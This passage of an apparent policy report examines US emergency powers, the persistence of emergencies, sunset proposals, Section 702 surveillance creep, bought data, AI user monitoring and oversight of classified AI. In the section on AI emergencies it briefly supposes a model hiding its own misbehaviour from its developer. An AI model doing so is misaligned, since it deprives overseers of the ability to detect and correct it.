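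The six justices agreed on the result but differed on the reasons. Some apply the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it grants a power of great economic or political importance. The three appointed by Democrats reject the doctrine. According to Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, the dissenters accept it in general but declined to apply it here because the law concerned national security. An AI developer who used the doctrine to challenge a security order would face the same disagreement.

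The ruling would probably do little to help such a developer anyway. It left IEEPA's other powers intact, and a ban on serving foreign customers fits the word "prohibit" much better than a tariff fits the word "regulate". The Court also avoided deciding how far judges should defer when a president says an emergency exists. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the cases, considers this the important unresolved issue.

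Trump also lost less than it first appeared. That same evening the White House announced a 10% tariff under a 1974 trade law, and the next day he said it would be 15%, the most that law allows (The UnPopulist's *Trump Has Other Means to Make Tariff Mischief*). This power is weaker because the tariffs can't last more than 150 days without Congress's approval. Even so, a president who loses one emergency power can often use another statute to achieve part of the same result.

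### Whether emergency powers only grow

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why emergency powers last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the US government grew in jumps during the world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. He compared this to a ratchet, which turns freely in one direction and catches in the other.

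Higgs offered several explanations for why government stays larger after a crisis. Governments in a crisis hide the cost of their actions, for instance by conscripting soldiers instead of raising taxes to pay them properly. New agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them. Laws and court rulings from one crisis can be used in the next, and the public gets used to a larger government. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies. Forty years later a Senate committee found that his emergency and three later ones had never ended.

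Posner and Vermeule, law professors who defend deference to the executive, doubt that there is a ratchet, at least for civil liberties. They ask why liberty would be easier to restrict than to restore, since the same politicians and voters control both decisions. Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the 20th century than at the start, despite two world wars and the Cold War. A measure may also survive a crisis because people have learned that it works, in which case its survival is not a failure.

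The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different subjects. Higgs was mainly explaining government control of the economy, while Posner and Vermeule are mainly discussing detention, speech and surveillance. Power over AI developers is closer to Higgs's subject. The rules for declared emergencies also provide a mechanism for emergency powers to persist, because a president can renew an emergency alone, while opponents need two-thirds of both houses to end it.

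If the ratchet argument means that emergencies never end, the Brennan Center's list, though a rough test, refutes it. Presidents declared 30 national emergencies under the Act between November 1979 and January 2001, and in mid-2026 presidents were still renewing only six of them. Presidents ended the emergencies over South Africa, Nicaragua, Haiti and Sierra Leone when the conflicts or governments behind them changed.

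Some of those emergencies ended only formally, however. In 1994 President Clinton ended an emergency over chemical and biological weapons by declaring a broader one over weapons of mass destruction, which is still in force. Export controls are even more relevant to AI. The statute behind them kept expiring, so presidents declared emergencies in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001 to keep the regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, the one that Lutnick used against Anthropic. The 2001 emergency still continued, partly because a few leftover provisions depended on it, and Trump renewed it again in August 2025.

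The emergency that President Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks has also lasted. Presidents have renewed it 25 years in a row, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. A companion order lets officials freeze the assets of people they link to terrorism. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on that system at the Treasury, wrote that nobody had decided it should be permanent, but renewal continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable".

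Evidence from other countries is more about misuse than duration. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored these provisions by how much they favour the executive and compared deaths from natural disasters across countries. After adjusting for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people die in countries whose executives gain more power, the opposite of what we would expect if emergency powers helped governments protect people. They also found that human rights suffer more after a disaster in countries where it is easier to declare an emergency.

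The researchers had not expected the result on deaths, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Badly governed countries might also both write such constitutions and handle floods poorly, and a comparison between countries can't fully rule this out. The study is still evidence against the assumption that a stronger executive saves lives in a crisis, but it does not measure whether the powers outlast the disaster.

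### How two states took powers back

State governors also have emergency powers, and these can be more intrusive than the president's. During COVID-19, governors closed businesses, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home. In an AI emergency, a governor might try to shut a data centre in the state or cut off its electricity, but a model running in several states could keep operating in the others.

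In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency in March 2020 under a 1976 law that required the legislature's approval to extend an emergency beyond 28 days. When the legislature refused to extend it beyond 30 April, she continued the emergency under a 1945 law with no time limit. In October 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that the 1945 law gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. Opponents had collected signatures for an initiative to repeal that law, and in July 2021 the legislature adopted the initiative, which the governor could not veto.

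Pennsylvania's legislature, like Congress, faced a veto when it tried to end an emergency. It voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency declaration, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could veto the resolution. The legislature then put constitutional amendments to the voters, who narrowly approved them in May 2021. A governor's declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority can end it sooner without the governor's consent, as the legislature did within weeks of the amendments' approval.

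Both states ended up with weaker emergency powers than they had before the pandemic, the opposite of a ratchet. Higgs's supporters could still point out that Whitmer's health department reissued many of her restrictions under a public-health law within days of the court's ruling.

The experience with pandemic lockdowns may not carry over to AI. Lockdowns affected almost every voter, every day, so it was easy to find people willing to sign a petition. An emergency order to an AI developer might burden only one company, its foreign customers and some researchers, and most people might not notice it. Asset freezes also directly affect few voters, and presidents renew the emergencies behind them year after year.

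### What is different about an AI emergency

An AI catastrophe "might not announce itself", according to *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive by a student who had interviewed safety researchers. Anyone can see when a hurricane begins and ends, but a model might help someone design a pathogen months before the first person fell ill, or hide its own misbehaviour from its developer. The article concludes that legislators should prepare, before a crisis, the authority for the government to shut down a dangerous system as soon as one begins.

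It makes sense to prepare in advance because Congress cannot draft a good law at short notice. But if nobody can see the crisis begin, an official has to decide that it has begun, probably based on a forecast or a test result. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026) warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Justice Robert Jackson made a more general version of this point in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. He wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) applies that line to Trump.

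Congress could reduce the guesswork by defining what triggers emergency powers. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Officials could easily apply such a threshold after a disaster, but before one they would still have to estimate whether a model could contribute to that much harm.

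The end of an AI emergency is even harder to identify. A government can declare a pandemic over when infections fall, but the danger from a model that can write cyberattacks remains after the attacks stop, because the model still exists and other developers will soon have similar ones. As with terrorism, officials who fear blame for a later attack, like British ministers after the 2004 detention ruling, will always have a reason to renew the emergency for another year.

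The people best placed to warn about AI risks also have money at stake. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI in September 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump was suspicious and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may believe what they say, since a slowdown would cost them sales. Another possible explanation is that a company in the lead may gain from emergency rules that stop smaller rivals from catching up.

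Officials can ask whether the company has handed over evidence that someone without a stake could test, and whether the restriction it wants would also bind the company. Guessing at its motives cannot settle the matter. Officials should be equally suspicious when a company stays silent, because a developer about to release a profitable model has a reason not to report a worrying result.

### Calling something an emergency and declaring one

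On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. He acknowledged that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress but said he "would be rather safe than sorry". The Cato Institute replied that his framing could discourage more careful discussion and make people less willing to listen if a real AI emergency occurred, such as a widespread cyberattack.

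The speech had no legal effect, as Cato acknowledges. A senator cannot declare a national emergency, and Sanders was asking Congress to pass safeguards, which is how legislatures normally deal with a danger. He has also tried to restrain presidents, helping to sponsor proposals in 2022 to end any declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, according to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*.

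On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency. It was disputable whether the country was short of energy, but the declaration was legally effective. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, later caused a real fuel shortage. That April, Trump tied five decisions under the Defense Production Act to his 2025 declaration. The emergency powers did nothing to lower prices, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Vowed to Stop an “Energy Emergency”*.

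Cato's warning about language still has some merit. A president would find it easier to declare an AI emergency if politicians of all parties were already using the word "emergency". But people who believe AI is dangerous have to be able to say so, and a rule about who can declare an emergency, and for how long, would protect against abuse better than asking senators to choose milder words.

### Making emergencies end

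Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed such a rule in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone only until Congress had time to meet and vote, perhaps a week or two. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, starting at 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every one after that. Ackerman took the idea from South Africa, whose constitution requires 60% for a second extension.

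Today 34 senators can keep an emergency in force. Ackerman's scheme, which requires rising majorities to extend an emergency, would let 21 senators end one after about half a year. Ackerman expected a president who knew this from the start to avoid measures that the opposition would find intolerable. He also wanted opposition members to hold the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they would see the evidence before they voted.

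Somin's proposals are simpler. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), he calls for firm limits on the executive, which EconoTimes describes in detail. A declaration under the National Emergencies Act would expire after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed a new law to extend it. Measures under IEEPA would last 30 or 60 days. Courts could also examine whether sanctions really respond to an unusual and extraordinary threat. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and Joshua Braver argue in a chapter that reform needs both new legislation and judges who do not simply defer.

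| | President can act alone for | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act today | A year, renewable without limit | A notice from the president |
| Somin | 10 to 14 days (30 or 60 under IEEPA) | A new law |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | Approval by Congress |
| Ackerman | A week or two | A simple majority, then 60%, 70% and 80% |

Cato cites Frazier's argument that now is the time to discuss how to limit the government's power in case someone declares an AI emergency. Frazier is right that agreeing on limits would be much harder during an emergency, when opponents of a power can seem not to care about the danger.

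A short deadline would suit an AI emergency that began with a specific discovery, such as a flaw in a model's safeguards. The government would have time to act, and Congress would have to hear its reasons within weeks. But Congress is often in recess. In September 2026, the House had one week of business left before a break scheduled to last until after the November elections. Under Somin's deadline, leaders would have had to call members back or let the emergency lapse, even if the danger had not passed.

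Ackerman's scheme is more likely to end a power too early. If AI remained dangerous for three years, four-fifths of Congress would have to agree more than a dozen times, and a minority could demand favours for its votes. He would answer that a danger lasting years is no longer an emergency, and that Congress should deal with it through permanent legislation. This seems right for AI, because it is so hard to tell when the danger has ended. It assumes, however, that Congress can pass such legislation. In 2026 Congress had many AI bills before it, including one that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development of AI.

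None of these reforms is easy to enact, because a president can veto a bill that limits presidential power. The bill that would have required Congress to approve emergencies after 30 days passed House and Senate committees in December 2024 with one vote against, and then died. Nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress when Schmidt discussed it in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. On Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, even scholars who defend some emergency measures want clear sunset clauses and active review by courts.

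A strict limit on declared emergencies would not have affected the order that cut off Mythos and Fable in June. Lutnick did not need an emergency declaration, because the 2018 export-control statute gives the Commerce Department permanent powers. If Congress limited emergencies to two weeks and left that statute alone, a president who wanted to control an AI developer would have one more reason to act by letter under the statute instead of declaring an emergency.

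## How surveillance powers spread to new uses

A sunset clause limits how long a power lasts, but officials can put the power to new uses long before it expires. Surveillance is especially prone to this because messages an agency collected for one purpose stay useful for others.

### What counts as surveillance creep

Surveillance creep is the spread of a monitoring power or its data to purposes or people beyond those lawmakers or judges approved. It is a form of function creep, a term that hundreds of publications use every year, mostly without defining it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a small extension of the existing system, but together the steps produce a different system that nobody has debated. People who describe such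 a change as "creep" instead of "innovation" are asking for that debate.

Surveillance creep happens when officials do something new and treat it as permitted under the rules they already have. It differs from a legislature openly voting to widen a power, because opponents can object before the vote. Congress held such a vote in 2024, when it increased the range of companies that have to help with Section 702 surveillance. Creep also differs from plain rule-breaking. An analyst who looks up an ex-partner's emails abuses a database without changing what it is for.

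A secret surveillance programme can later become law. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration ran one called Stellarwind, and in 2008 Congress wrote parts of it into law as Section 702, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

An article from the AI Now Institute objects that Koops's definition makes creep sound like an exception, when repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally work. This is a good reason to ask in advance how a system could change, and there are at least four ways:

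- Officials find a new purpose for old data. Police might search a database meant for catching foreign spies to solve a burglary.
- Analysis gets cheaper. An agency that could always read certain records, but could afford to read only a few, buys software that reads them all.
- Agencies merge datasets. A list of phone locations and a list of home addresses may each reveal little, but together they can show who visited a clinic.
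- Officials redefine what counts as a search. If some way of looking at data is not a "search", the rules on searches don't apply to it.

### How Americans' messages enter a foreign-intelligence database

Section 702 is the best-documented American example. It works like this:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court what kinds of intelligence they want and what procedures the agencies will follow. A judge reviews this once a year but does not approve individual targets.
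2. Analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad. US companies hand over the targets' messages, and the agencies have to limit how they keep and use any that came from Americans.
3. Analysts search the stored messages by name, phone number or email address. They can search for an American without a warrant.

Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the agencies could not lawfully have targeted that American. The FBI's rules require a search to be aimed at finding foreign intelligence, reasonably tailored to that purpose, and based on specific facts that make success likely.

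Officials argue that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. Some searches also help the person being searched for. Of the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, 786 were for victims, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. But Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that in all his years on the Senate Intelligence Committee he had heard no convincing security argument against a warrant requirement with exceptions for emergencies.

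The courts have not settled whether the government needs a warrant to search this data for a particular person's communications. A federal trial judge ruled that it had needed one to search for Agron Hasbajrami's. The House narrowly rejected a warrant requirement in 2024, according to Lawfare.

### The 278,000 improper searches

In May 2023 the government released a surveillance-court opinion from April 2022 that mentioned more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. According to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, FBI staff had searched for people involved in the George Floyd protests of 2020, people with alleged links to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate.

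People often misread the figure of 278,000 searches. Fox News assigned them all to the year ending in November 2021, but Lawfare's summary of the opinion gives no such period, so 278,000 may not be an annual rate. The judge's figure covers searches of "raw FISA-acquired information", a broader category than Section 702 data. The number of bad decisions was much smaller than the number of searches, because FBI staff could enter thousands of names in one batch, and each name counted as a separate search.

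Surveillance powers can spread to new uses even when the rules prohibit those uses, as they did here. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers traced many improper searches to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal standard, and that the problem lasted from about 2016 to 2021. When many staff misunderstand a rule for years, they can turn a foreign-intelligence database into a general investigative tool without anyone deciding that they should.

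The FBI then made some simple changes. From 2021 its system left Section 702 data out of a search unless the user chose to include it, and a lawyer had to approve large batches. In 2024 Congress required approval and a written reason for every search for an American, and banned most searches that looked only for evidence of a crime. The official counts fell steeply:

| Reporting year | FBI searches for Americans |
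|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation into foreign hackers who were attacking US infrastructure accounted for most of the increase in FBI searches in 2021, so a high count doesn't necessarily indicate abuse. Several officials now fear that the FBI searches too little and could miss a serious threat. They blamed paperwork, frequent audits and the fear of losing access after a mistake, known as "FISA jail". Nobody has measured how much these factors discourage searches, and none of the staff who told the inspector general that they run searches said they were reluctant to do so.

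### Filters that escaped the count

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a feature in the FBI's main search system. An analyst looking at a foreign target's messages could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, pick a name and see only that person's messages. The FBI had treated this as sorting the results of an earlier search. The department's lawyers concluded that it was a new search and that some of the people chosen were probably Americans.

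Because the FBI did not consider the filter a search, its system did not prompt analysts for a reason or a lawyer's approval, and did not record each use. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, rebuilt it to log every use, and switched it back on later that year.

The government has a reasonable defence, because an analyst who used the filter saw only part of what the original search had already returned, and the department's lawyers thought that most uses would have met the legal standard. But the original search was about a foreigner, and the analyst then singled out an American, whom the extra rules protect. Nobody can check the lawyers' view either, because the FBI kept no record of the searches.

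A similar problem came up in 2026. On 17 March a surveillance-court judge approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. The New York Times reported that the judge had ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools, because using them to narrow results to one American amounted to a search for that person. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm those details but obtained government talking points that acknowledged possible "deficiencies". The Justice Department was appealing, according to a later Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The opinion was still secret in late October, although a legal deadline for releasing it or a summary had passed in September.

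The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes the ruling as evidence that the FBI replaced one unlawful filter with another, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If so, the surveillance power expanded through redefinition. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether officials misread an unclear rule in good faith or deliberately evaded a clear one.

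### What the FBI's 99% figure leaves out

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in 2026 that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", a figure he attributed to the surveillance court (Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). Other official figures are close to his, with 98.9% in the fact sheet and 98.6% from the inspector general for the year to April 2025.

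The inspector general relied on Justice Department lawyers, who had reviewed 9,089 searches and found fault with 127. Only 68 of those failed the legal standard for a search, so 99.3% of the searches reviewed met it. Most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval. Of the 68, 37 were typing errors, 13 were too broad, usually because the user forgot an approved limit, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The FBI's behaviour seems to have improved a great deal.

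But the reviewers could examine only searches that FBI staff had labelled as being about Americans, so unlogged searches are missing from both the violations and the total. Suppose analysts had also used filters to single out Americans 1,000 times that year without the required approval. The compliance rate would then be 8,962 ÷ 10,089, or about 89%. With 9,089 such uses, it would be about 49%. Both counts of filter uses are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one.

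Patel said his audit covered every recorded search, but an audit of those records cannot resolve the criticism. Auditors would have to look for ways of reading Americans' messages that the system does not record, as Justice Department lawyers sometimes do by watching FBI staff at work.

The audits are also less secure than the power they check. Congress required the Justice Department to review every FBI search for an American, but that requirement was to end no later than 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the department to continue the reviews after that, because the FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and the bureau was merging it into another division.

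### How Section 702 lapsed without stopping

Congress had postponed Section 702's expiry from April to 12 June 2026. In late April the House voted 235–191 for a bill to renew it until 2029 and ban a central-bank digital currency, but the Senate refused to take the bill up. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired the next day. Democrats opposed the extension because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

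Collection continued because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that after that they will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

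The transition rule protects the agencies from a sudden loss of intelligence, which is sensible if the lapse comes from a political quarrel. But it also weakens the sunset clause, because a deadline pressures a power's supporters only if missing it has consequences. In November, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

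Clayton still wants an early renewal because he fears companies will stop cooperating. Two providers did privately warn in 2024 that they would stop complying if the law expired. But the government can ask the surveillance court to force them, and in 2008 that court held that it could enforce orders issued under an earlier law after that law had expired.

In November the Attorney General, the CIA director and Clayton asked Congress to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control in January. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the intelligence committees, also want it renewed by then. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger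 bill. Reform groups object that legislators would then get no separate vote on a warrant requirement.

The annual defence bill is the legislation most likely to include Section 702. On 18 November it was still unclear whether negotiators would add it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### Bought data and cheap analysis

US agencies can also buy personal data from brokers, who get it from phone apps and other services. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Yet the government can buy similar information from a broker without a warrant, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains.

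Unlike advertisers, police who buy these records can arrest people. The people in the records also gave them to an app, often without realising that anyone would sell them, let alone to the police. Both points weigh against the defence that, because advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same records, it would be odd to prohibit only the agencies that protect the public.

AI makes bought data much more useful. More than two dozen groups warned in a November letter that AI tools were making it cheaper to reveal Americans' habits, associations and beliefs by compiling and analysing their data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

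Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to review one person's records. Reviewing the records of 250 million people would take almost 42 million hours, or about 21,000 analysts working for a year. No agency would spend that much effort on people it had no reason to suspect. If software could do the same job for one cent a person, it would cost $2.5 million. Most people would then lose the protection that the expense of reviewing their records had given them, even though the law had not changed.

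AI can also merge records that don't share a name or number. It might use a phone's nightly location to work out where its owner lives, match the address to a voter list, and link the person to social-media posts written under another name. Each match could be wrong, and later analysts may not realise it was a guess.

Government purchases of data also help to explain the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contracts that allow "any lawful use". Buying Americans' data is generally lawful, so the Pentagon could presumably use a model supplied on those terms to analyse it. The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit such surveillance, which would also bind later officials.

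### Why an accurate test still flags mostly innocent people

Suppose an agency uses AI to look for dangerous people in a population of 250 million, of whom 2,500 are threats. The AI flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else.

- It flags 0.99 × 2,500 = 2,475 threats and misses 25.
- It also flags 0.01 × 249,997,500, or about 2.5 million people who are not threats.

If a test is right about 99% of people, but innocent people outnumber threats by 100,000 to one, only about one in every 1,000 people it flags is a threat. Even a small error rate among so many innocent people produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

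Agencies would not normally arrest everyone on such a list. They could run a second test on the people flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 2,450 threats and 25,000 other people would remain. But two tests that use the same purchased data will often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag someone for living next door to a suspect.

The test works better on a smaller group. If investigators have evidence that narrows the search to 10,000 people, 100 of whom are threats, the same test flags 99 threats and 99 people who are not. The FBI's rules already require specific facts before a search. This requirement protects privacy and also makes the results more useful. An agency that drops it because analysis now takes few resources may end up with more leads than it can follow.

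### Britain's rules for data with little privacy

British intelligence agencies hold "bulk personal datasets", which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. A 2016 law required the agencies to get a warrant from a minister, approved by a senior judge, for these datasets, even when the data was public. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

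The head of an agency can now authorise the use of such a dataset, normally with approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. The commissioner can also approve a whole category for a year, letting the agency add datasets of that kind without asking again. Officials judge the expectation of privacy by factors such as whether people made the data public themselves and how widely others already use it.

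The agencies wanted the change partly to train AI. A model that translates messages or picks out unusual ones must be trained on huge amounts of ordinary material, such as news articles and public records. The old procedure was about as burdensome for a collection of newspaper articles as for a list of passport holders. Private companies were training models on similar material without needing a warrant.

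Parliament debated and passed the law openly, so adopting it was not creep. The law could still allow creep later, because the test concerns the dataset and not everything an agency might do with it. Someone who doesn't mind strangers seeing a holiday photo they posted may still object to a spy agency using it, along with millions of others, to build a facial-recognition system. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that even public information can fall within a person's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it.

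An agency that trains a model on a dataset can delete the dataset and keep the model, which may reproduce parts of the data and can make other data easier to analyse. The agency may still need a warrant for that other data, but the commissioner who approves a category of harmless text does not decide how powerful the resulting tool should be.

### Monitoring the people who use AI

Some monitoring exists to contain AI itself. Most of it is in the hands of companies, and it takes three main forms.

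AI developers check who their customers are. OpenAI limits its strongest hacking model to approved partners. Since April 2025, it has also asked some organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use certain other models through its API.

AI developers also use small AI models called classifiers to scan conversations for signs of danger, such as a request for help with a pathogen. The developer can then block the answer or pass the conversation to its staff. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, but generally not to look for it. The law also lets providers give messages to the authorities when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's June promise to inform the government of malicious activity goes further.

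Reporting by cloud providers is less developed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule that President Biden's AI order had called for, along with identity checks on foreign customers. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

The security case for such monitoring is strong. A person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may leave no other trace, and an attacker can split a plan between several companies' models so that only someone who could combine the records would notice it. Verifying customers also lets a developer give security researchers a model too dangerous to offer to everyone.

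The same records would be valuable for other purposes. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and an identity check attaches their names to what they say. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit. The order was unrelated to security and later ended, but it shows that a company may be unable to keep its promise to delete data when someone else needs it.

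Once a classifier scans every conversation for signs of a biological attack, its operator could extend it to tax fraud or plans for a protest with little extra work. Because real threats are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms, and each added subject would produce more. These would especially affect novelists, doctors and security researchers, who have good reasons to ask about alarming things.

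Officials could redefine what surveillance is allowed by interpreting "malicious activity" more broadly than Anthropic expected, or by arguing that nobody has searched a conversation until a human reads it. US courts generally treat a company's search of its own service as private, so the constitutional limits on government searches do not apply unless the government instigates the search. If officials hint at export controls to pressure a developer into scanning for something, a court would have to decide whether the scan was still voluntary.

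The government could also use Section 702 to collect foreigners' chats with AI. An AI company that stores its customers' conversations resembles the cloud providers that the law already covers. Collecting chats would pick up fewer Americans' communications than collecting email, since the other party to a chat is a machine, but a foreign customer might paste in an American colleague's messages or share a workspace with an American.

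This monitoring covers ordinary customers but misses a careful attacker who runs an open model privately. It still catches careless attackers and those who need abilities that open models lack. As open models improve, its security benefit will shrink unless hosted models stay well ahead, but the records it produces will remain just as revealing.

Deleting records early is the simplest protection against new uses, because no one can repurpose a deleted conversation. Anthropic's 30-day retention limit for Fable provides some of this protection, but evidence of an attack may be deleted before investigators discover the attack. A developer could keep flagged conversations longer and delete the rest, but then the people who decide what to flag would also decide whose records are kept.

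## Oversight of AI used in secret

Once Justice Department lawyers learned about the FBI's unlogged filter, they could easily understand what it did. If the tool had been an AI model that flagged people as suspicious, even its makers might not have been able to explain why it flagged someone.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks calls the secret use of AI by national-security agencies a "double black box." The outer box is secrecy, because classification hides what an agency does, and Congress and the courts rely on the agency for most of their information. The inner box is the AI, because users and even programmers generally cannot follow how a model arrives at a recommendation.

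Deeks argues that AI makes each part of an overseer's job harder. To decide whether an operation was legal, an overseer must now also decide whether using an AI model in it was legal. To decide whether the operation was wise, the overseer needs to know how good the model's predictions are. When something goes wrong, the official, the programmer and the supplier can each blame the others. When a committee asks an official for reasons behind closed doors, the official may only be able to offer the model's output. Deeks adds that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even in people acting in good faith.

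Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, questioned whether generally accurate AI differs in kind from the secret techniques agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. He has a point, since nobody can inspect an informer's reasoning either. An agency can even test a model on thousands of cases with known answers, which it cannot do with an informer. But only people with access to the model can run these tests, so secrecy also prevents outsiders from using them to compensate for the AI's opacity.

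Classified use of AI is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools that help decide what to classify. He blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications, and an Air Force notice acknowledged that officials frequently classify too much. The tools could reduce overclassification, but if they learn from past decisions they could also repeat it across far more documents.

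### What each overseer can see and do

Lawyers inside the agencies see the most, and see it earliest. They can read secret plans before an operation and advise that it would be illegal. Deeks also wants them to help decide whether an agency should use a model and what data the model should be trained on. But they will struggle to trace that data, especially when a contractor trained the model. Their superiors can also overrule or dismiss them. Lederman said intelligence staff under President Trump must "give the president the intel he wants or be fired". That is a critic's description, but a lawyer who believes it will be slower to object.

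Inspectors general usually review an agency's actions after they have happened. They can read their agency's classified files, interview its staff and recommend changes, but they cannot order the agency to stop. The Defense Secretary can also block a Pentagon inquiry into sensitive matters such as operational plans, although Congress must then be told. An audit depends on records, as the audit of the FBI's searches did. To audit an AI system, an inspector would need records of the model's inputs and outputs and of which version was running. If the supplier has since updated the model, the same input may produce a different output.

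Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents, cut funding and change the law, but they cannot direct an operation. Deeks worries that members will not know what to ask about, because they may not realize that an intelligence report drew on AI or how much a weapon did without human approval. They may also have little desire to investigate, since both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

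*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares the American rules on what officials must tell Congress, which depend on who carries out the operation. Officials must tell the intelligence committees about covert action, though the president can at first limit this to eight senior members of Congress. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours. Section 395 of title 10 of the US Code sets the same deadline for sensitive military cyber operations, but the Pentagon can report other cyber operations together in a quarterly briefing. If an AI system attacked a foreign network in January and officials did not class the attack as sensitive, Congress might first hear of it in a summary that spring.

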